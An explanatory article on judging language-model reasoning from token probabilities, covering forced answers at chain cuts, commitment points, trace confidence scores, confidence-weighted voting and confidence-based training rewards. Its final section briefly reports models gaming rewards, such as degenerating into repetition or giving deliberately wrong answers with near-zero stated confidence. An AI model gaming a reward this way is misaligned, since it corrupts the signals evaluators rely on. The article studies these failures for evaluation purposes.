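Suppose a model reasons about the diamond syllogism before it answers. In 60% of its chains it argues that the conclusion follows, and then gives "valid" a probability of 0.99. In the other 40% it notices that the transparent gems need not be diamonds, and gives "valid" 0.01. The probability of "valid" given only the question is the average over all the chains:

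P("valid" | q) = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

| | Probability of "valid" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Average over chains | 0.598 | 0.67 |
| After a chain that argues for "valid" | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| After a chain that argues for "invalid" | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The entropy is as low after the mistaken chain as after the sound one. The average of 0.598 measures how often the model reaches "valid", while the 0.99 measures only how confident the model is after one particular chain.

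Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* that the token probabilities of five models rose once the models moved from reasoning to answering. The share of tokens with a log-probability above the average for the whole response was 3% to 20% higher in the answer than in the reasoning.

Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, tested whether entropy predicts errors better when it is averaged over the reasoning as well as the answer. They used three reasoning models that accept images and three benchmarks. Entropy averaged over the whole response was higher for wrong answers in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Entropy averaged over the answer tokens alone was usually a weaker signal, and it was higher for wrong answers in some combinations and lower in others.

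A response can have low entropy overall and still contain a serious error. In one pair of examples, a model compared maps correctly when they matched what it had learned from text, but failed on an altered map after its attention to the image had faded. Its entropy-based confidence differed by only 3 percentage points between the two examples.

### Cutting the chain at successive points

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced a way to follow an answer through a chain.

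1. Have the model write a complete chain of thought, and split it into sentences.
2. Keep only the first k sentences, starting with none.
3. Add a prompt that asks for the answer immediately, and read the probability of each option.
4. Repeat for every k, and compare each forced answer with the answer after the full chain.

Plotting the probability of the final answer against k gives a curve. These are three invented examples:

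| Sentences kept | "23,596" for 347 × 68 | Right answer to an easy science question | "invalid" for the syllogism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The multiplication shows a late rise in confidence, which suggests that the model needed the written working. The science question shows an early plateau, so the text contributed almost nothing to the choice of answer. The model may have been justifying an answer it already had, or checking that answer and confirming it. The syllogism shows a reversal, which is good evidence that the chain changed the answer, but not that it did so for a good reason, since a reversal can just as easily go from right to wrong.

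Lanham and colleagues ran this test on a 175-billion-parameter assistant with eight multiple-choice tasks and 100 chains per question. The chains averaged only four sentences. They summarised the results for each task with the area over the curve, which is roughly how often a forced answer differed from the full-chain answer, averaged over the cuts. In a second test, they put a mistake into one sentence of a chain and had the model continue from there.

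| Task | Area over the curve, chain cut | Area over the curve, mistake added | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On AQuA, the full chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, so the answer was 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it was clearly using the text. On LogiQA, chains changed many answers but hardly raised accuracy, so a strong effect on the answer does not mean that the reasoning is good.

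Differences between tasks are harder to interpret. A model that gets 96% of ARC Easy right without a chain cannot change many answers without making them wrong, so its early plateau may only mean the questions are easy. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) raises a related objection to how Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes. They measured how often a model gave the same answer with and without a chain, and treated agreement as a sign that the chain was unfaithful, meaning it misrepresented how the model reached its answer. But a model that does not need a chain can still write an accurate one, and Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the answer is settled may be faithful.

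### Early commitment in reasoning models

Reasoning models write much longer chains, and their answers often settle well before the end. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science, cutting each chain after every sentence. At each cut, they closed the model's thinking section, added "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the highest next-token probability and the answer that followed.

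Confidence usually rose in one jump. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500 problems, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 26B typically reached it after 13% to 23% of its chain and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%, depending on the task. Text after the boundary often contained hedges and apparent rechecks, but these rarely changed the answer.

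The text before the boundary seems to help determine the answer. Chains in which the model first became confident in a different answer and then revised it were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains for a set of competition problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered the same share after it. When they altered 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%.

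This comparison overstates the difference somewhat. When the researchers altered numbers before the boundary, they deleted everything after it, so no later text could correct the errors. When they altered later numbers, the sound reasoning before the boundary was still there. Even so, making half of the later numbers wrong changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model still uses that text.

The study also left out every chain where the model answered correctly with no reasoning, and every chain that raised the probability of the right answer by less than 0.5. The remaining chains therefore all show a large rise in that probability, though it may be spread over several sentences, and nearly all of them reach the right answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined chains that led Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, to wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. In 33.8% of these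 chains, the wrong option was the most probable by the midpoint and remained so.

A model can commit to an answer early and still reason validly. *Drop the Act* (2026) places the commitment point at the first cut in the reasoning where the model, if forced to answer, answers correctly. It notes that a valid proof can continue with a long restatement after that point, and that a short invalid proof can end there. The curve shows when the answer became available, but checking whether the steps support it still requires reading them.

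### How forcing an answer distorts the curve

An answer forced by interrupting the model can differ from the one it would have reached by continuing. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) distinguishes the chance that the model is right if stopped now from the chance that it is right if it continues. For example, two chains may each have a 50% chance of ending correctly if they continue. If the first has a 75% chance of being right now and the second has a 25% chance, stopping both would improve accuracy on the first and reduce it on the second.

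To separate the chance that an immediate answer is right from the chance that the final answer will be right, Zhou and colleagues took 90 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had a correct answer to a mathematics problem. At each point they inserted a sentence that claimed there was an error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. When they forced the model to answer immediately, 32.2% of its answers were right and 64.4% repeated the planted answer. When they let it continue reasoning, 93.6% of its final answers were right, compared with 94.4% without the planted sentence. A curve of forced answers would therefore have shown a sharp reversal at that sentence, even though the model nearly always recovered.

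Such recoveries also make real losses look more common than they are. Zhou and colleagues selected 379 points where the same model had a correct answer, without looking at how the chains ended, and sampled four continuations from each. Accuracy fell by only 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the 379, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

The results also depend on the procedure. Some cut chains produced an answer without the forcing phrase, and in 14% of these, only one of the forced and unforced answers was correct. Checking more often finds more changes. With checks every 512 tokens, Zhou and colleagues found that 5 of 240 chains lost a correct answer, compared with 7 when they checked every 256 tokens.

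Limiting the length of the chain can have a larger effect. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used a problem in which the model has to notice that a trip to the car wash requires taking the car. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking mode seemed to reduce the rate of wrong answers to between 45% and 95%, depending on the condition, but many chains ran out of tokens before giving an answer. With 4,096 tokens, the rate was 85% to 100% and the apparent benefit disappeared.

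An evaluator can guard against these problems by both forcing an answer at each cut and sampling several full continuations from it. If both kinds of answer change at the same sentence, that sentence probably influenced the model's answer. If only the forced answer changes, the model may just be repeating the last thing in its context.

### The information each step adds

The same cuts can give each step a score. The usual choice is the change in the log-probability of the right answer a:

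gain_k = log P(a | q, first k steps) − log P(a | q, first k − 1 steps)

For the multiplication, the gains are 0.69, 1.25, 1.04 and 0, and they add up to the total rise in log-probability. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) uses a similar measure, the change in the perplexity of the right answer, to score steps in medical reasoning. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a large share of 50,000 sampled steps had gains near or below zero.

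A step can be necessary even if it doesn't raise the probability of the answer. If the chain had begun "Split 68 into 60 and 8", that sentence might not have made 23,596 more likely, though every later step depended on it. Scoring each step by its gain in probability therefore favors the step that makes the answer easy to predict, which may not be the one that solved the problem.

When the right answer is unknown, an evaluator can measure how much each reasoning step lowers the entropy over possible answers. But a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. Suppose a step moves the probabilities of two answers from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats whichever answer is right, but the log-probability of the right answer rises by 0.59 if the model favours it and falls by 1.61 if the model favours the other.

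In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) studied when falling entropy signals progress towards the right answer, testing sixteen open models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and science questions. In base models, steps that lowered entropy did not reliably raise the probability of the right answer. The link was generally stronger in post-trained models, but it could weaken on problems beyond a model's ability, where evaluators would most like to rely on falling entropy. Fine-tuning a model on worked solutions strengthened the link, which supports their explanation that it comes from training on reasoning that leads to correct answers.

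### Averaging confidence over the whole trace

Another group of methods forces no answers. The evaluator reads the probabilities the model produced as it wrote the chain, or trace, and combines them into one score. For a trace of T tokens, three common scores are

average log-probability = (1/T) × Σ_t log P_t(chosen token)

average entropy = −(1/T) × Σ_t Σ_v P_t(v) × log P_t(v)

self-certainty = −(1/T) × Σ_t (1/V) × Σ_v log(V × P_t(v))

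Here P_t is the next-token distribution at position t, and v runs over a vocabulary of size V. Average log-probability depends only on the probabilities of the tokens the model generated, while entropy uses the whole distribution. Self-certainty measures how far the distribution is from giving every token the same probability. All three measure certainty about the next token rather than about the answer.

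#### Deep Think with Confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, used a relative of self-certainty that needs only the k most probable tokens at each position:

C_t = −(1/k) × Σ_j log P_t(j)

A higher C means more confidence. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a C of 3.08, because the two unlikely tokens have very negative logs, while nearly equal probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give 1.10. As *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, the formula does not use the probability of the token the model wrote, so the score at a position is the same whether the model chose a likely or an unlikely token there.

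An average over thousands of tokens can hide a short stretch where the reasoning went wrong. Fu and colleagues therefore also averaged C over overlapping windows of about 2,000 tokens and took the mean of the lowest 10% of those averages. Another version, tail confidence, covers only the last 2,048 tokens.

They used these scores to improve voting. The model answers a problem 512 times, the evaluator keeps the most confident 10% of traces, and each remaining trace votes for its answer with a weight equal to its confidence. With weights, two votes of 16 for one answer beat three votes of 10 for another. These are some of the results for competition mathematics:

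| Model and test | One trace | Majority of 512 | Top 10% by weakest windows | Top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.5% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

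Using confidence raised DeepSeek-8B's score considerably, made no difference to Qwen3-32B's on HMMT, and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's on the same test. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong answers. Weighting all 512 votes by average confidence, without removing any traces, gave almost the same results as a simple majority. Each test has only 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% is less than one problem. Repeating the vote 64 times reduced the noise from sampling traces but not the noise from having so few problems.

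The method can also save computation by stopping a trace when the model's confidence in a window falls below a threshold. On AIME 2025, this cut GPT-OSS-120B's token use by 84.7%, and accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for the majority vote.

The result can depend on the length of the window. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) varied this length and found that the weakest-windows score first became worse at separating correct traces from incorrect ones, then better again.

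#### Deep-thinking tokens

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared trace scores with a measure taken from inside the network. A model passes each position through a stack of layers, and only the last one produces the output distribution. They converted the numbers at every earlier layer into a next-token distribution and found the first layer whose distribution was close to the final one. If that layer was in roughly the last 15% of the stack (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model), they counted the token as a deep-thinking token. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in the trace. The distributions for stock words such as "and" tended to settle early, while those for the results of calculations settled late.

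The researchers tested eight versions of GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on three sets of competition mathematics problems and GPQA Diamond, with 25 responses to each question. For each measure, they sorted the responses by score into five equal groups and correlated the groups' scores with their accuracy.

| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy | Range over 32 model–test pairs |
|---|---|---|
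| Length in tokens | −0.59 | −0.99 to 0.87 |
| Average log-probability | 0.53 | −0.86 to 0.98 |
| Negative entropy | 0.57 | −0.80 to 1.00 |
| Self-certainty | 0.61 | −0.53 to 1.00 |
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.69 | −0.66 to 0.98 |

The deep-thinking ratio had the highest average correlation and the fewest negative correlations, two out of 32, compared with three for self-certainty. But no measure was dependable for every model. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking on AIME 2024, all the confidence measures and the deep-thinking ratio had negative correlations, so the more confident traces were less often right.

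Correlations over five groups look stronger than the relationship among individual traces. If the groups had accuracies of 60%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 68% at evenly spaced scores, the correlation would be 1, even though accuracy rose by only 8 points from the lowest group to the highest. With five groups, the correlation can also depend on the scale of the scores. Negative perplexity and average log-probability rank traces identically, so they should produce the same groups, yet negative perplexity had an average correlation of only 0.22.

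#### Falling entropy

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (*ERR+*, 2026) looked at changes in entropy instead of its level. On AIME 2024, entropy dropped more often and by larger amounts from one token to the next in correct traces than in wrong ones. Its running average also fell more sharply in correct traces and tended to stay high in wrong ones.

When the drops in entropy along a reasoning trace are added up, a large total can come from repeated swings as well as from a lasting decrease. If entropy falls from 1.1 to 0.1, returns to 1.1, and then repeats the cycle, the drops total 2.0 even though entropy ends where it started. A steady fall from 1.1 to 0.1 totals only 1.0.

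A fall in entropy at a single step is a poor indicator of whether the step is right. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used five models to compute entropy in mathematical solutions where people had marked the first wrong step. The change in entropy distinguished correct steps from first errors about as well as guessing, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.53. Correct solutions did end with lower entropy than incorrect ones, even after the researchers removed the final steps that only state the answer. The course of entropy over a whole solution may therefore help to rank solutions.

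### Difficulty, length and style

Confidence can be higher in correct traces even when it does not measure the quality of their reasoning. Suppose a model gets an easy question right in 90 of 100 traces, always with a confidence of 0.9, and a hard question right in 10 of 100, always with a confidence of 0.5. Confidence cannot separate right from wrong traces on either question. Yet when an evaluator pools the two questions, confidence averages 0.86 in the right traces and 0.54 in the wrong ones.

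The five-group correlations and Jiang and colleagues' entropy curves both pool traces from different problems, so differences in difficulty could explain part of these results. Voting compares traces of the same problem, so difficulty cannot explain its gains. DeepSeek-8B's rise from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT is therefore better evidence than the pooled correlations, though the other two models' results show that the effect does not always appear. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes another control, which compares the tail confidence of right and wrong traces at the same success rate on a problem.

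The length of a reasoning trace can predict accuracy almost as well as confidence does. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, shorter traces were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.61 for self-certainty. Zeng and colleagues found that their confidence measure was higher for shorter responses. The most confident quarter of Qwen's responses had 31.4% higher accuracy than the least confident quarter and were 57% shorter.

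Chen and colleagues' voting experiment separates these measures better. They had GPT-OSS-120B answer each problem 48 times at medium reasoning effort, then took a vote among the answers from all the traces or from half of them.

| Traces in the vote | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% |
| Shortest half | 87.3% | 88.0% | 77.3% | 73.3% |
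| Half with highest self-certainty | 87.3% | 91.3% | 78.0% | 76.0% |
| Half with highest deep-thinking ratio | 94.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 74.7% |

Self-certainty matched or beat length on all four tests, but was worse than using every trace on three of them. The researchers calculated self-certainty and the deep-thinking ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each trace. On AIME 2025, the deep-thinking ratio worked about as well this way as it did with the full trace. Fifty tokens are barely enough to restate a problem, so the ratio may reflect a promising start or a style of writing more than the quality of the later steps.

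Length is associated with error partly because traces that finish early are mostly correct. Zhou and colleagues forced the 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer at regular intervals between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy among the traces still running fell by 8.3 points over that range. Answers in the traces that continued improved by 8.5 points, but the removal of those that finished lowered the average by 16.8 points. In a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 4.4 points even though answers in the continuing traces improved by 20.0 points.

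Higher entropy can even be a good sign. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 512 responses from Qwen3-14B to each AIME 2025 problem. Average entropy did not separate good responses from bad ones, but the total entropy of the most uncertain 0.5% of tokens was higher in the better responses. A model trained on a fifth of a training set chosen by this total averaged 31.3% on mathematics tests, compared with 23.9% for a random fifth and 29.1% for the longest fifth. The total grows with length, and choosing the longest examples achieved about 70% of the improvement over random selection.

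Style is the hardest factor to rule out. Fu and colleagues link falls in confidence to words such as "wait" and "however", so a model that writes them out of habit will get a lower score. In one trace that Zeng and colleagues examined, an early "Wait" had above-average probability and introduced a useful correction. A late one had very low probability and reopened a step the model had already confirmed, but one trace cannot establish a general pattern. An evaluator could test for style by scoring a paraphrase of each trace written by another model. If the gap between the scores of right and wrong traces narrows after paraphrasing, wording had produced much of it.

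### Training a model to be confident

If confident traces are more often right, developers can try rewarding confidence, which requires no answer key. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) used self-certainty as the only reward. Training was stable and improved performance when self-certainty was used only to weight responses relative to one another. When the researchers maximised self-certainty directly, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, while self-certainty kept rising.

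*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that rewards computed from a model's own outputs eventually fail, however carefully developers tune them. The paper compared five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because a phrase becomes very predictable once the model has written it several times. Self-certainty and agreement with the majority answer deteriorated most slowly.

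If 60% of a model's chains on the syllogism wrongly end in "valid", rewarding agreement with the majority will push that share towards 100%, making the model certain of a wrong answer. On a question where 60% of chains are right, the same reward improves accuracy. Training without an answer key therefore tends to strengthen whatever answer the model already favours, and the average result depends on how often that answer is correct.

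Developers can reduce the problem by tying the reward to correctness. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, find the number in a calculation about which the model was least certain, leaving out numbers copied from the question. If the entropy there is H, the confidence part of the reward is

α × e^(−H) for a right answer, and −β × e^(−H) for a wrong one

where α and β are positive constants. At an entropy of 0.1, e^(−H) is 0.90, and at 1.5 it is 0.22, so a confident error costs about four times as much as a doubtful one. Across four models, average accuracy on two sets of school mathematics problems was 90.7%, compared with 88.6% after conventional training. But Wang and Zhang had also changed the earlier fine-tuning stage, so the confidence reward may account for only part of the gain.

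Jiang and colleagues reward drops in entropy only when the final answer is right, so plausible but wrong solutions get no bonus. They do not treat each drop as proof of a correct step. In a second phase, they train for shorter responses. The full procedure raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 8.7% and shortened its responses by 20%. A reward tied to stated confidence can also fail. In work by Tan and colleagues, models learned to give deliberately wrong answers with almost no confidence. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues suggest limiting how close to 0 or 1 the stated confidence can go.

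Rewarding a model for confidence can make its confidence less useful for evaluation. A low-entropy trace may be a sign that the model found a clear route to the answer, but after this training it may only reflect the reward. If every answer ends up with a confidence of 0.99, the AUROC is 0.5, however well confidence separated right from wrong answers before. Rewards tied to correctness should do less damage, but the relationship they create between confidence and correctness may not hold on unfamiliar problems. An evaluator who uses trace confidence therefore needs to know whether developers trained the model on it, and should recheck how well it predicts correctness after each round of training, using new questions with known answers.
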